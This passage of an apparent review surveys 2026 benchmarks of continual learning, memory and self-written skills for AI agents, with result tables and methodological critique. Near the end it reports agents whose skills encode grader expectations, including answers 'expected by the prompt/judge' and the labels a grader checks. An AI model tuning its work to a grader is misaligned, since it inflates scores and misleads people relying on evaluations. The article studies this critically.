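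The table also has no stateless runs to separate learning from caching, and a variant could be easier or harder than the original. Comparisons between agents are hard to interpret because Codex ran on GPT-5.5 and the others on Claude Opus 4.6, and only Hermes, Claude Code and Codex had a 15-minute time limit.

### How often does ordinary work repeat itself?

Designers of a compositional stream choose how much reuse it contains, and the gains grow with the reuse. Such a stream is good for telling memory designs apart but a poor guide to what an agent would gain in an ordinary job, where the next task may have little to do with the last. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gains aren't estimates for a random sample of tasks, because they selected test tasks that had support in the training set and room for improvement. Xue and colleagues note that their families are synthetic and that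 they tested each one in isolation, so lessons from one family could not interfere with another.

Several newer benchmarks use task sequences that are just as engineered. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), an agent in a simulated home practises simple jobs, such as putting a cup on a table, before harder ones that combine the same actions, such as tidying a room. A language model wrote the task descriptions, and people checked them. *ContinualSkillBench* has 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains, ordered so that later subtasks are harder and offer more opportunities for reuse. Working through them in sequence generally helped, but how much varied widely by model and domain.

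Another approach is to keep events in the order they happened. *SWE-Bench-CL* does this in part with its bug reports, and *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes FutureSim, in which agents forecast world events as the news comes out. The amount of reuse then depends on the historical sequence. If there is little, the benchmark has the same trouble separating good memories from bad ones as any naive stream.

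The evidence on how often tasks recur is thin. Gao and colleagues started with 2,605 tasks and kept 1,108 of them, or 43 percent, in their graph of tasks with shared Abilities. Their strict rules for merging descriptions probably lower this figure, while drawing all the tasks from four specialised benchmarks probably raises it. In *SWE-Bench-CL*, 37 percent of the issues have a possible dependency on another issue. *Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work, with nearly 24,000 real input files and five task formats modelled on common situations at work, but its designers also decided how the tasks connect. Finding out how often tasks recur at work would require records from a real workplace, and none of these figures comes from such records.

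How much this matters depends on the memory design. If a fraction p of an agent's work resembles the compositional coding stream in *AgentCL* and the rest resembles the naive one, ExpRAG's expected gain is 17.7p − 5.2(1 − p) points, because it gained 17.7 points on the first stream and lost 5.2 on the second. That gain is positive when p is above about 23 percent. The same calculation gives thresholds of 7 percent for MemProbe, 19 percent for ReMem and 71 percent for DC-RS. LangMem, Mem0 and Agent Workflow Memory don't help at any p, because they scored below the agent without memory on both streams. If about 40 percent of tasks have a useful precedent, three of the seven designs should help on average.

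That calculation assumes that a memory works as well in a mixed stream as in a pure one, which is doubtful. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* tested agents over 12 rounds of code repair with several recurring families of tasks. With the same proposed and accepted skills, a skill that was useful in its own family could help or harm overall performance depending only on which tasks could retrieve it. A mixed stream gives an agent more chances to retrieve the wrong lesson, so the true thresholds are probably higher. PATH-Bench tests this more directly, using sequences with set proportions of helpful and harmful tasks.

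## How much do the strongest agents improve with experience?

Three benchmarks from June to November 2026 tested recent commercial models on streams of tasks designed to let agents reuse earlier experience. In Continual Learning Bench, the best agent closed about a quarter of the gap between its stateless score and the maximum. In Continual Learning Exam, the best agent completed just under half of the work, but the runs don't show how much of that came from experience. In Continual AutoResearch, agents that kept their history found good solutions sooner but seldom ended up with better ones.

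### Three conditions for a learnable stream

Asawa and colleagues accept a stream of tasks into Continual Learning Bench only if it meets three conditions. Agents must start well below the maximum score (headroom), which excludes anything a model could already know from its training. The tasks must share a structure, such as a database's naming conventions, that an agent can discover but isn't told. Earlier tasks must also produce feedback, such as error messages or failed tests, that helps with later ones.

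They argue that nobody could meet these conditions by chaining tasks from existing benchmarks, because designers choose those tasks to be varied and independent. Their own bug-fixing stream comes close to such a chain, though, since it takes 19 bugs from SWE-bench, nine from one small Python project and ten from another. Agents also start closer to the maximum on this stream than on any other, with stateless scores between 0.31 and 0.53 out of 1.

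Two authors review each proposed stream. Two or three experts in the field then judge whether the work is realistic, whether early discoveries would help later, and whether the improvement would be large enough to measure. The experts spent about two hours on each round. They judged the design on paper, so their approval doesn't prove that anyone can learn the structure in the time available. Snorkel AI, the data company that helps run the benchmark, is still collecting human scores for some of the tasks.

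The disease stream shows why human scores would help. Experts agreed that an agent could learn the stream's structure, but the best agent's learning curve stayed flat. The stream also fits the third condition poorly, because the agent never sees its score and has to notice for itself where five studies with different biases agree.

### A database that changes halfway through

The database stream meets the conditions more clearly. The agent answers 40 expert-written questions about Amazon reviews of 150,000 products in three categories. Nobody tells it how the ten tables are organised. Column names are abbreviated, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. Electronics has no table of product attributes. One column holds an outdated average rating to catch agents that don't look closely.

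The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries the agent used, and a wrong answer scores 0. To count verified purchases in electronics, for example, an agent that has already noted the right table and column needs one query and scores 0.93, while an agent without those notes needs two or three and scores 0.87 or 0.80.

After question 20, a migration makes part of this knowledge false. It adds a column of updated prices for electronics but leaves the old price column in place. It moves review dates for musical instruments into separate year and month columns and deletes 30 percent of the old values. It also renames the table of instrument attributes and drops some of its rows. The old price column is probably the most misleading, because a query based on an old note still runs and returns a plausible but outdated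 price.

On this stream, experience seems to help mainly by turning wrong answers into right ones. Stateless agents averaged only 0.09 to 0.21, too low for the gains to come from saving a query or two. An agent that answered every question correctly with three queries would score 0.80, so the stateless agents must have got most questions wrong or used nearly their whole budget. Asawa and colleagues also observe that the stateless score often falls to zero when the stateful one doesn't.

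### Results for twelve agents

Asawa and colleagues tested five models released between December 2025 and April 2026. They tried full-context learning, Mem0, ACE, Claude Code, Codex and a notepad that the agent rewrites and sees again at the next step.

The table gives normalized reward and normalized gain in percent, averaged over the six streams, with 95 percent intervals. The cost is for one pass through all six. Codex has no intervals because it mostly had a single run.

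| Agent | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
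| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 ± 4.7 | 16.4 ± 3.8 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 ± 3.4 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 ± 4.1 | 6.2 ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

All twelve agents have a positive average gain, but gains differ greatly between streams. The next table shows the normalized gain for each stream, calculated from the per-stream reward and gain totals that Asawa and colleagues publish.

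| Stream | Full context, Sonnet 4.6 | Full context, GPT-5.4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | Notepad, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 | Average of all 12 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 71 | 57 | 42 | 53 | 13 | 52 |
| Database | 25 | 24 | 36 | 19 | 7 | 23 |
| Radio | 24 | 38 | 20 | 17 | 0 | 21 |
| Bug fixing | 23 | 7 | 27 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Poker | 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Disease | 7 | −2 | −3 | −48 | 13 | −4 |

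The sales stream accounts for more than half of the average gain. Each year, the agent sees one store's sales for the past year and forecasts five years of demand for a set of products across three stores. The simulated company deletes older data, but a stateful agent can keep its own copy and fit its model to data from several years and stores. A stateless agent has to estimate growth from one store and one year. Most of the gain may therefore come from having more data.

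Good records help on the radio stream too, because the agent has to keep reporting transmitters that fall silent for long periods. All the agents had nearly the same stateless score, about 0.22. Full-context GPT-5.4 reached 0.51 by remembering channels it could no longer detect, while ACE did not improve. No agent can reach the maximum score of 1.0 on this stream because the correct answer includes some channels that hardly transmit during the first 30 scans, so the normalized gains are slightly too low.

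In poker, the agent must work out how an opponent plays and adjust its own strategy. One opponent calls every bet, which an agent could discover within a few hands. An expert strategy based on the opponents' rules would win about 1,139 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) over the 120 hands. The best agent won 343, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 even in a stateless run with full context. Results across the streams suggest that these agents benefit from storing facts and data but rarely from drawing conclusions about how to act. Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in PAST-Bench, where agents gained more from remembering and updating facts than from reusing a procedure.

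### Does plain context beat a memory system?

Asawa and colleagues conclude that full-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. The fairest test compares agents that share a model, and with GPT-5.4, full context and Mem0 have nearly equal gains (20.1 and 20.2 percent) at the same cost. Mem0 gained more on databases, bug fixing and poker, while full context gained more on the other three streams. Full context has a higher average reward (20.1 against 15.1), but the intervals overlap widely.

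With Sonnet 4.6, full context finished 1.5 points ahead of Claude Code, well within the margin of error, and about seven points ahead of the notepad. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than full context, which came last of the twelve agents. On the sales stream, Sonnet 4.6 with full context gained 71 percent, more than Claude Code's 65 percent, although Asawa and colleagues write that no full-context agent matched Claude Code there.

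The notepad's poor result with GPT-5.4 depends heavily on the disease stream, where its gain was −48 percent. Without that stream, its average gain would be 19 percent, against 24 percent for full context. Its stateless score on the disease stream was 1.38, while the other four GPT-5.4 agents had stateless scores between 0.38 and 0.99. Each stateless baseline is a single run, so the loss could partly reflect a baseline score that was high by chance.

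The public leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain gives different averages from the paper. In late November 2026 it still listed the same twelve agents, with no newer models. With GPT-5.4, the average gain is 22.4 percent for Mem0, 18.9 percent for full context and 15.6 percent for the notepad. With Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code and full context tie at 24.1 percent. The radio results are identical to those in the paper, so the differences may not come from new runs. A different choice of maximum scores could also produce them.

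The results still support a weaker claim, that no memory system was clearly better than keeping everything in context and that ACE was clearly worse value. ACE cost $62.80 for a gain of 8.6 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash with full context gained 16.4 percent for $7.60. The comparison also favours plain context because the streams have only 12 to 120 tasks. A memory system should be most useful to an agent that works for months and would outgrow its context.

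### How agents misread their own experience

Two transcripts show agents failing to use what they had seen. In one, from the sales stream, an agent received a score of 0.945 and decided that it had overestimated demand in New York, including for a king-size bed frame. It flattened its forecast for the bed frame to about 228 a year for the next five years. After the next score, 0.936, it decided it had underestimated the same product and forecast a rise from 321 to 580.

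An agent can learn almost nothing about one product from a 0.009 drop in a score that covers 75 predictions. The growth rates in this stream are also constant, so the agent should have become more confident in its estimates over time. Instead, it gave the latest score more weight than several years of sales data.

In the disease stream, by contrast, an agent had seen all the evidence it needed for its fifteenth dataset but didn't connect it to the task. It had read the descriptions of three other studies that measured family history, protein levels and cognitive test scores. The new dataset lacked these variables, which defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. The agent decided that those groups came from "a different study schema that don't apply here" and gave all 28 the same survival estimates. It scored 0.005, about as well as the naive forecast.

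### A stronger model on the database task

In November 2026, Anthropic ran the database stream with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it. If Anthropic used the benchmark's own scoring, Opus 5.5 without memory beat all twelve earlier agents, even when they kept their state. The best of them, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.55.

Memory added 0.18 for Opus 5.5 and 0.35 for Claude Code with the older Sonnet 4.6. But Opus 5.5 had less room to improve, and its normalized gain was larger, at 53 percent (0.183/0.345) compared with 44 percent.

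The comparison is loose, because the harnesses may differ and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, a stateless score of 0.655 leaves much less room for improvement on this stream than there was in June. Some of the apparent need for experience was probably a lack of skill at exploring an unfamiliar database within 15 queries.

### Five assignments in a row

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, tests newer models on longer pieces of work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 job roles. Each task is a series of five assignments, or levels, like the Ibex project, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The agent works through all 120 tasks in a fixed order and keeps its persistent state throughout. Its score is the share of the 600 levels it passes, with unreached levels counted as failures.

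The benchmark compares two conditions. In the first, the agent submits its work once per level. In the second, an agent that fails learns which category of requirements it missed and can revise and resubmit once. It doesn't see the individual requirements or the reference answer. The table shows 6 of the 17 combinations of harness and model. The last column is the cost of a full run with the retry.

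| Agent | Levels passed, one attempt (%) | Levels passed, with retry (%) | Full ladders, one attempt (%) | Full ladders, with retry (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 42.2 | 47.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 | $721 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 40.2 | 6.7 | 19.2 | $506 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8 | 33.2 | 11.7 | 17.5 | $211 |
| Hermes, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3 | 33.7 | 8.3 | 15.8 | $395 |
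| Hermes, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8 | 27.3 | 4.2 | 13.3 | $97 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | $48 |

The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, finished 28 of the 120 ladders even with retries. Across all 17 combinations, feedback and a retry added a median of 5.3 percentage points, or about 32 levels. Sonnet 5 gained 13.2 points, but its token use more than doubled.

A better score after a retry doesn't show that an agent learns across tasks. The agent is repairing work it has just done, with a hint about what is wrong, which requires no memory of earlier ladders. Even without the hint, a second attempt would raise the pass rate through luck alone. Each extra pass also opens the next level, so a small improvement early in a ladder can add several levels to the total. An agent that learned across tasks would do better on its first attempts at later ladders.

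The experiment also had no run that wiped the agent's memory. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring what retained knowledge adds would take a matched comparison, with the harness reset before each task. The 47.7 percent score was measured with memory retained, so without that comparison we can't tell whether Opus 5 would have done worse starting each ladder from nothing.

With one attempt, the median agent passed 50 percent of the second levels it reached and 75 percent of the fifth levels, but this increase is not clear evidence of learning. An agent reaches the fifth level on the ladders it finds easiest, so the pass rate would probably rise even without learning. Also, 88 of the 120 ladders refer back to files from earlier levels, and those files stay in the workspace, where even an agent with an empty memory could read them. Measuring what carries over between levels would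 require resetting the harness at every level, because resetting it only before each ladder measures what carries over between ladders.

The harness made a large difference. With retries, the same six models passed an average of 28.2 percent of levels in Hermes and 16.8 percent in OpenClaw. Hermes also used 1.9 times as many tokens, partly because it reached more levels. Its lead could come from better memory or just from better handling of files and tools, and a reset run would help separate the two. Newer models didn't always do better. With Hermes and one attempt per level, Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 21.0 percent of levels, Gemini 3.7 Flash 25.3 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 21.2 percent.

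Differences of a few points may be noise, since the two conditions are separate runs. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, both harnesses passed slightly fewer first levels in the run that allowed a retry. An extra attempt can't lower the pass rate by itself, so the drop came either from chance or from something the agents stored from earlier ladders.

Grading errors may also lower the scores. A submission passes only if it meets every requirement, and the number of requirements rises from 19 at the first level to 37 at the fifth, averaging about 27. The grader, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash, agreed with human judges on 96.9 percent of requirements. If its errors were random, a flawless submission with 27 requirements would pass only about 42 percent of the time. The effect would be much smaller if the errors cluster on a few ambiguous requirements, as they probably do, but grading errors may still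 explain some of the low completion rates at upper levels.

### Research agents that keep their history

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* includes the reset runs that *Continual Learning Exam* lacks. Its tasks are small machine-learning research projects. The agent gets data and usually 30 minutes to write code, run experiments and submit as many solutions as it likes before choosing a final one. It never sees its score on the hidden test data.

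The projects come in nine families of three to five tasks. In three of the families, the agent predicts different outcomes from the same artificial dataset, so knowing which features matter can help with the next task. Another family has equations that become simple after a change of variables. It also includes one equation that doesn't, to catch agents that apply the change without checking. The other five families use real data for tasks that include traffic and electricity forecasting. Dataset names are disguised so that the agents can't recall published solutions.

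The stateful agent keeps its transcript, code and results from one task to the next. The researchers compare it with the stateless agent on the first working solution, the final solution and search efficiency, which is the best score so far, averaged over the whole time budget. The score is zero until the first working solution. If two agents with a 30-minute budget both reach 80 points out of 100 with their first working solution, one after 3 minutes and the other after 12, and neither improves on it, their final results are equal but their search efficiency scores are 72 and 48.

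The table shows stateful minus stateless scores in points, averaged over the task families. It leaves out the first task in each family, when neither agent has any experience.

| Agent | Stateless final score | Gain in final score | Gain in first solution | Gain in search efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +1.3 | +7.5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | −1.0 | +6.1 |
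| OpenCode, Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +1.8 | +21.3 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 | +3.0 |

All five agents searched more efficiently with their history, but only Sonnet 4.6 produced clearly better final solutions. That gain may come from a few tasks, since its median gain was only 1.3 points. A quarter of the way through the time budget, agents with their history led those without it by an average of 24 points. By the deadline, the average lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead.

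Most of the efficiency gain comes from getting started faster. Kimi K3 produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes earlier with its history than without it. Over a 30-minute task with a typical score of 73, that alone accounts for about 22 points, which is its entire gain. After the first working solution, the stateful agents improved slightly less than the stateless ones. Agents can adapt a working script from the last project in a few minutes, but they don't seem to become better researchers.

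The smaller gains in search efficiency may be due to chance. The researchers repeated the comparison three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, and its gain varied by up to 7.1 points. They call this variation small relative to the overall effects, which is true for the two agents that gained about 21 points, but the other three gained between 3.0 and 7.5. Every agent except GPT-5.6 Sol had only one pair of runs. All five gains are positive, which is some reassurance, because that would happen by chance about once in 32 times if each gain were equally likely to be positive or negative.

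On the artificial datasets, the benefit of experience generally grew as the agents completed more tasks, as expected if they were learning. When the researchers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's time budget on one family from 15 to 60 minutes per task, the gains in final score and search efficiency shrank because the stateless agent had time to catch up. But the gains in first solutions grew, perhaps because the agent had more useful work from each earlier task to build on.

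To find out what carried over, the researchers started a new session for every task in an experiment on the energy forecasts. Agents could receive only cards that an agent had written after earlier tasks, listing its claims, the evidence for them and when they applied. Some agents got cards from the same stream, some from an unrelated stream, and some got none.

Compared with unrelated cards, relevant cards improved the first solution by 2.6 points for Opus 5, 5.9 for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but made all three less efficient afterwards. Sonnet 4.6's first solution was 2.9 points worse with relevant cards, but its search score was 25.6 points better. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and unrelated cards gave about the same final improvement over no cards. This suggests the useful part was general advice about running such projects, though one stream is limited evidence.

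The logs contain examples of both helpful and harmful reuse. Sonnet 4.6 took a forecasting pipeline from one task and recalibrated it for the next, and an agent in Codex adapted an idea about seasonal patterns to data recorded at a different frequency. But very specific cards kept Sonnet 4.6 on a weaker type of model. Other agents found a strong solution early, then replaced it with one that fitted the practice data better and the hidden test data worse.

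## Do agents do better when they write their experience down as reusable skills?

In Continual AutoResearch, three of the four agents tested made a better start on a new project after reading short cards of lessons from related work. Skills store such lessons in files with a fixed format. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and Codex and other major harnesses have since adopted it.

### A skill file and the cycle behind it

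A skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents. The file opens with a name and a one-line description. The agent uses these to decide whether to read the rest. An invented skill for the Ibex project might look like this:

```
---
name: counter-regression-check
description: Compare a processor core's event counters
  with two reference models before and after a patch.
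---
1. Find the simulator's build file. Do not assume a path.
2. Build the unpatched core and run every counter test.
3. Apply the patch, rebuild, and run the same tests.
4. Compare both sets of results with the two models.
```

Common mistake: comparing cores built with different settings.
```

An agent that writes its own skills attempts a task, extracts a procedure from the attempt, and stores it as a file. When a later task arrives, the agent selects a file, reuses the procedure, and revises it if the result was poor. *ContinualSkillBench* runs this cycle in three turns per task. The agent first receives the task and an index of its skills, then does the work, and finally gets the grader's feedback with a prompt to create or revise a skill. The prompt's instructions are to write methods that will apply to unseen tasks and to leave out task numbers and absolute file paths.

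An agent can fail at writing a sound procedure, opening the right file or following it correctly. If, for example, it succeeds at these steps 70, 70 and 80 percent of the time, its experience helps on only about 39 percent of the tasks where it could. *Skill1*, a training method for such agents, trains one model to select, use and write skills jointly, with the outcome of the task as the only reward.

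### How much does a good skill help?

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on single tasks, with no learning from one task to the next. The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight domains, and a specialist would need at least an hour for 81 of them. Eighteen combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times without skills and three times with skills that human contributors supplied. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and every combination improved by between 4 and 26 points.

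In one task, agents had to find places at risk of flooding from river-flow records. Without a skill, they improvised a statistical method and passed 1.9 percent of the time. With a skill that specified the distribution the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose and the functions to fit it, they passed 68.5 percent of the time. Across the benchmark, skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, probably because models have already learned the standard procedures in those two fields.

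These averages are on the high side because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they chose skills from the top quarter for quality. Even so, skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. In the cases they audited, the skill often called for a more elaborate method than the task needed, or replaced a simpler one that the agent would have used on its own. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because the task set keeps changing. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) uses 87 tasks, only 79 of which were among the 86 in an earlier paper.

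Li and colleagues also asked three agents to write their own skills. In one session, an agent read the task and its files and wrote skills for it. The agent was told not to solve the task at this stage. It then attempted the task in a new session with only those skills. The table shows pass rates in percent.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-supplied skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
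| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The agents wrote these skills before gaining any experience of the task, so this experiment tests whether an agent benefits from writing down what it already knows. It evidently didn't, but the size of the drop in score is doubtful. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues audited, the agent never opened the skills. An agent that doesn't read its skills should score about the same as the baseline, but the reported score was 11 points lower. Missing runs could explain at most three of those points, so the runs with self-written skills probably differed from the baseline runs in some other way.

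### Writing a skill from one example

In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared four ways for a model to write a skill and tested each skill on several instances of the same task. These instances differ in their data, values or wording. The benchmark has 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms or checking software for vulnerable components, and 100 instances in all. Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent failed at least half the time without a skill and that an agent could solve with a skill written by a person.

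Each method starts from the task's instructions and one instance:

- One-Shot writes the skills immediately.
- Self Feedback tries them out and revises them once.
- Teacher Feedback lets the model question an expert teacher after a failed attempt. The teacher has the human-written skill but gives only hints.
- Skill Creator follows Anthropic's own multi-stage procedure, which includes looking for edge cases and running automated checks.

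Six models wrote skills, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always used them, so differences in the results come mainly from the skills. Zhong and colleagues scored the text of the skills, the agent's steps and the final result. In the table, coverage is the share of key points that the new skill includes. The key points come mostly from the human-written skill. The scores for the four methods are averages over the six models.

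| Method | Coverage (%) | Skills the agent opened (%) | Tokens per attempt | Passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | – | – | 727,000 | 10.2 |
| One-Shot | 37 | 71 | 461,000 | 30.4 |
| Self Feedback | 37 | 67 | 390,000 | 31.1 |
| Teacher Feedback | 40 | 60 | 528,000 | 27.5 |
| Skill Creator | 41 | 84 | 406,000 | 27.3 |
| Human-written | 93 | 88 | 590,000 | 74.5 |

Averaged over the six models, the best method closes about a third of the gap between no skill and a human-written one. Zhong and colleagues put the figure at about 45 percent, but that fits only the best pairing of method and model, One-Shot with Sonnet 4.6, which had a pass rate of 38.8 percent.

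Self Feedback beat One-Shot by less than one point, so agents gained almost nothing from trying out a skill after writing it. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having a written plan rather than from experience. Self-written skills helped here but not in SkillsBench, perhaps because a 10 percent pass rate can't fall much and because the agents opened most of the skills.

The gains also depended on the kind of work. On office tasks such as offer letters and court forms, the pass rate rose from zero to between 31 and 54 percent. On two miscellaneous tasks, tidying a folder of files and running a temperature simulation, the pass rate was 17 percent without a skill and lower with every method.

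Larger models wrote better skills only up to a point. Averaged over the four methods, skills written by the smallest models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, led to pass rates of 22 and 27 percent. Skills written by the two larger models from each company all led to pass rates between 31 and 32 percent.

### A skill library against plain history

Zhong and colleagues test each skill on variants of one task. ContinualSkillBench tests whether a growing skill library helps over sequences of linked tasks in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. About 70 percent of the tasks share at least one core skill with an earlier task, but earlier tasks cover only about 36 percent of a typical task's core skills. In finance, for example, an early task is to report a company's cash holdings for two years, and a late one is to write a program that computes its cost of capital.

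The researchers compared three conditions. Independent agents keep nothing from earlier tasks. Agents with plain history keep the context and the grader's feedback from earlier tasks. Agents with a skill library have the same history and can also write and revise skills. The table shows average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the tasks on which every condition produced a valid answer.

| Model and domain | Independent | Plain history | Skill library |
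|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, law | 0.585 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, finance | 0.432 | 0.542 | 0.556 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, healthcare | 0.380 | 0.655 | 0.620 |
| Opus 4.7, law | 0.556 | 0.633 | 0.595 |
| Opus 4.7, finance | 0.438 | 0.403 | 0.460 |
| Opus 4.7, healthcare | 0.422 | 0.658 | 0.631 |
| Average | 0.469 | 0.585 | 0.582 |

Experience clearly helped, but writing it down as skills was no better on average than using the plain history, and each approach scored higher in three of the six comparisons. The results depended more on the type of task. On questions with one exact answer, the skill library scored higher in five comparisons and tied in the other. On open-ended answers, which a language model grades against a list of criteria, plain history scored higher in five of six. A written procedure seems to help an agent get a strict format right, but it may push open-ended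 answers towards an old pattern.

Some of what these agents learned was probably how to take the test. On the healthcare questions with one exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex improved from 0.32 to 0.86, with or without a skill library. It more likely learned the expected answer format than that much medicine from a few dozen questions. The published skills support this explanation. One that GPT-5.3-Codex wrote for reading financial tables includes advice on choosing the figure "expected by the prompt/judge". One by Opus 4.7 for medical questions lists vaccination schedules, but it also gives the output file's path and a reminder that the grader may use a list of criteria. Those last two details raise benchmark scores but would be useless in a clinic.

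### Do stronger models profit more?

Across all five domains, the skill library and history together raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score by 0.098, GPT-4o's by 0.077 and Opus 4.7's by 0.058. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, started at 0.25, while the other two started between 0.56 and 0.57. As a share of the gap between each model's starting score and a perfect score of 1, the gains are 22 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex, 14 percent for Opus 4.7 and 10 percent for GPT-4o. The weakest model gained least on this measure, but strength alone doesn't explain why GPT-5.3-Codex gained so much more than Opus 4.7, which started at about the same score.

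The skill libraries may partly explain GPT-4o's small gain. GPT-4o wrote 384 skills over the 500 tasks and reused them less often than GPT-5.3-Codex, which wrote 205. In mathematics it wrote 97 skills for 100 tasks, so it was mostly writing a separate skill for each task. One of its finance skills is a short function that selects records between two dates, which most models could write from scratch. GPT-5.3-Codex more often merged related lessons into one procedure, which leaves fewer files to choose from.

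A model also has to be able to do the work before it can learn from it. The researchers tried Qwen3-32B on the finance tasks and stopped after 32 of them. More than half of its shell commands had failed, and on one task it kept resubmitting the same broken Python code.

*SkillFlow* (2026) found a similar pattern on 166 tasks in 20 families, such as document fraud detection and distribution centre auditing. Tasks in a family follow the same workflow, which should make it easier to reuse a correction learned on one of them. Stronger agents turned their experience into compact, reusable procedures, while weaker ones often wrote skills and then failed to use them. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), which uses SkillFlow as one of its benchmarks, also reports uneven gains from repeatedly improving what an agent stores. The improvements added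 10.2 points for GPT-OSS-20B but no more than 2 points for three other open models, too little to rule out chance.

*EvoClawBench* (2026) is designed to show what an agent learns from its own run. Agents do each of 100 tasks without skills, with skills they wrote beforehand, and with skills they wrote after a first attempt. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the attempt, which SkillsBench can't do. However, the agent then repeats the same task, and the record it uses to write the skill includes grading details, so a skill that only stored the answer would look like learning.

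### Why the files don't beat the history

A skill leaves out anything its author didn't expect to matter later, but the full history keeps it. Until the history grows too long for the model to use, which may take more than 100 tasks, any mistake in writing, selecting or revising a skill puts the skill at a disadvantage.

Some skills are wrong. In a SkillsBench task, an agent had to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. Its self-written skill stated as a crucial fact that the scan was in millimetres and included a script to convert the units. In both runs, the agent used the script without questioning it, and the mass was wrong by three orders of magnitude. Li and colleagues later changed the grader to accept the millimetre reading too, so the units may have been ambiguous. The skill presented a guess as a fact, so a later reader had no reason to doubt it.

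Other skills are too specific. For a task about web pages whose layout jumps around, Claude Code wrote its skill inside the environment where it would later be graded. The skill listed the faulty components and the labels that the grader checks. The agent passed with it, while the human-supplied skill failed. However, Claude Code's skill would be useless for any other website.

Asking for more general skills doesn't necessarily help. When Zhong and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 three examples of an office task instead of one, its One-Shot skills became broader, but the pass rate fell from 57 to 23 percent. With five examples, it was 28 percent. They suggest that the model dropped useful details to accommodate all the examples. The experiment covered only three tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

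Selection is another weak point because agents can't benefit from skills they don't open, but opening them isn't enough. In SkillLearnBench, agents opened 84 percent of the skills from Skill Creator, the most of any method, but passed least often with them. Those skills had clear procedures but left out more than half of the key points.

Revision helps only if the agent learns something new between versions. Zhong and colleagues ran four rounds on the same three office tasks with Sonnet 4.6. With Self Feedback, accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply, whereas with Teacher Feedback it kept rising. They conclude that the improvement in skills comes from outside feedback. In the main results, however, which cover all 20 tasks and six models, Teacher Feedback scored three points below One-Shot.

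Models also rarely put working code in their skills. At least 98.9 percent of the skills from each method contained only instructions, while a third of the human-written ones came with scripts. Li and colleagues found scripts with tested default settings among the features of the ten most helpful sets of skills. An agent can run such a script without interpreting a description of the procedure.

### Where skills do pay

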